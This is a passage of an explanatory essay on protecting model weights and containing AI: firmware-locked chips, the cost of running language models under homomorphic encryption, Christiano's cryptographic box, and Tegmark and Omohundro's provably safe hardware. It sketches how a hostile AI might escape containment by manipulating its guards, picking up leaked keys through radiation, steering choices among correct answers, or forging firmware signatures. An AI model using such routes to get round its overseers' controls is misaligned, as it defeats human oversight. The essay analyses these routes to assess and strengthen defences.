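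Better building security would not stop the host of a deployed chip from installing the firmware, because the chip is in the host's own building. The lock is meant to restrain the host, and building security would only keep other people out. It would help if the chip were in the developer's own data centre, where an intruder would have to reach the chip or take over its server to install the firmware.

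The developer could stop sending keys to chips of this type, which would protect future models but not the ones already delivered. Only replacing the chips would solve the problem completely. The NSA warns of "costly hardware replacement" and advises looking for quantum-resistant firmware signatures before buying equipment. Some of these signatures depend only on hash functions, which compute a file's fingerprint, so an attacker has no elliptic curve or lattice to exploit. A cautious maker could also permanently build two different kinds of key into the chip and require a valid signature for each.

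### The cost of computing without decrypting

Attested hardware and licensed chips both have to decrypt the weights somewhere in the host's building. Homomorphic encryption avoids this. RSA in its simplest form gives an idea of how it works. It encrypts a number *a* as *a*<sup>*e*</sup>, with arithmetic that wraps around at a large fixed number. Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives

*a*<sup>*e*</sup> × *b*<sup>*e*</sup> = (*ab*)<sup>*e*</sup>

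which is the encrypted product. Someone can therefore multiply *a* and *b* without knowing either. Fully homomorphic encryption supports addition as well, and the two together are enough for any computation.

Researchers who run language models this way mostly use a scheme called CKKS. It allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row on an encrypted value before a slow step called bootstrapping has to refresh the value. CKKS also can't compute functions such as exponentials directly, so researchers approximate them using additions and multiplications.

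The computing time fell considerably in 2026. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reported 366 seconds on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion weights and an input of 128 tokens, about 96 words. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a model and input of the same size, or 25.3 seconds with eight chips.

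Without encryption, this work takes about two trillion operations, or 7 milliseconds on a chip that performs 300 trillion useful operations a second. Encryption therefore makes it roughly 14,000 times slower. These times cover only reading the input, and writing an answer requires another pass through the model for each token. *Cachemir* (2026) proposes speeding up those passes by reusing encrypted results from earlier tokens.

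A frontier model would be much slower still. Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time, and the text determines which part. A server that can't read the text can't skip the unused weights, so it would probably have to calculate with all of them. If the computing time grows in proportion to the number of weights used, processing 96 words would take about nine hours on one H100 and cost $18 at $2 an hour.

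Both systems also protect only the user's text. The user holds the key, and the weights sit unencrypted on the server. To protect the weights, the developer would have to encrypt them and keep the key. That would take even more computing, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. The answers would also come out encrypted, so the developer would have to help decrypt each one. The customer would still depend on the developer for every answer, as with an ordinary online service, but would pay for thousands of times more computing.

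In return, a host who attacked the hardware would find only encrypted numbers. To decrypt them, an attacker would have to steal the developer's key or break the encryption. CKKS relies on a structured-lattice problem closely related to those behind the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The quantum attack that Claude found on those problems is far too slow to run.

### Christiano's cryptographic box

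Homomorphic encryption could in principle also protect the world from a model. Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) imagines an AI called Hal that is clever enough to design a safe, or "friendly", AI but may itself be hostile. Researchers encrypt Hal and run it on a computer kept away from the secret key, so all its output is encrypted. After a while they destroy Hal and test, still under encryption, whether it has produced an AI that an automatic checker certifies as friendly. They decrypt only the checker's yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only its output.

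The argument that this would contain Hal works by contradiction. If Hal could affect the outside world in a way that a computer could detect, an observer without the key could tell an encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program. Secure encryption prevents this, so Hal would have broken the encryption. The box is therefore as strong as the encryption, however intelligent Hal is.

Christiano acknowledged that the known schemes were very inefficient and relied on a new, unproven assumption about lattices. The computer that uses the key might also leak it through radiation that a very capable AI could pick up. He suggested using a quantum computer or shredding the key to prevent this.

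The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the friendliness test. He thought it very unlikely that people could verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. The proofs he had in mind were meant to preserve the programmers' good intentions as an AI modified itself. Certifying a finished AI from an enemy would require much stronger proofs. Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the superintelligence could supply the proof. He conceded that even defining friendliness formally might be as hard as the original problem.

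Another commenter thought the AI might still find a way to manipulate its guards. Christiano replied, "The weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine." This seems right, so the box is most useful for questions whose answers a simple program can check completely, such as the factors of a large number. Even then, the AI can influence people by choosing among correct answers when a question has several.

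The computing overhead is a more immediate obstacle. *FHE can't save us* estimates that homomorphic encryption multiplies the computation required by 1,000 to 1,000,000, and argues that no company would accept this for training a frontier model. It also warns that if the encryption did contain a superintelligence, whoever held the keys would control it.

### Proofs about physical chips

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that every powerful chip run only programs that come with a mathematical proof that they meet a safety specification. An AI could write the program and the proof but not the checker, which can be simple enough for people to trust. One existing checker has only 300 lines of code. The hardware would erase its keys if it detected tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible".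 Nobody could use even a published model in a way that the chip's rules forbid.

Today's models would not run on such a chip, because neural networks are too messy to verify easily. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using other AI systems to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. This was still a research goal in 2023.

A second objection is that a proof covers a mathematical description of a chip, which may not match the physical chip an attacker has. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". A proof can also stop applying without any change in physics. For example, a proof about encrypted memory could reasonably assume that a memory module stores what the processor writes to it, but a circuit board with $159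 in parts made that assumption false.

Tegmark and Omohundro partly anticipate this. Their list of open problems includes a rigorous theory of hardware, with limits on the error from treating a physical device as a computation. They would also like a proof that a chip's sensors detect every physically possible attack, and they warn that an enemy could trigger self-destruct mechanisms as sabotage. The theory and the proof are sensible goals, but until someone achieves them, the guarantee covers the software much better than the chip.

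Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that explicit proofs are necessary. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. But such a way can exist without anyone being able to find it. An attacker could guess a 128-bit AES key on the first attempt, with a chance of 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>. The statement "Nobody can decrypt this file without being given the key" is therefore strictly false, but the file is safe in practice as long as no attack is much better than guessing.

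That condition is a problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's own design, because their chips would check cryptographic signatures as well as proofs. Nobody has proved that forging those signatures is hard, so an AI that forged one would not have done anything provably impossible. The 2026 chip would still accept the forged firmware even if every line of its start-up program had been proved correct.

*Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes homomorphic schemes that need no unproven mathematical assumptions, but they work only on quantum computers. A comment on *FHE can't save us* suggests secure multi-party computation, which splits the work among several parties so that none of them sees all of it. Some versions also avoid these assumptions and run much faster, but they fail if enough of the parties collude.

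Some locks might survive even if public-key encryption failed. In a passage that Willison quoted in July 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed AI's new skill at cryptanalysis because it came while the world was choosing new standards. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems, or where we live in "Minicrypt". Minicrypt is the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which symmetric ciphers and signatures can be secure but public-key encryption can't. In that world, Christiano's box would fail, but a chip could still check its firmware with hash-based signatures. Developers could still ship encrypted weights, but only to chips that already held a shared secret key.
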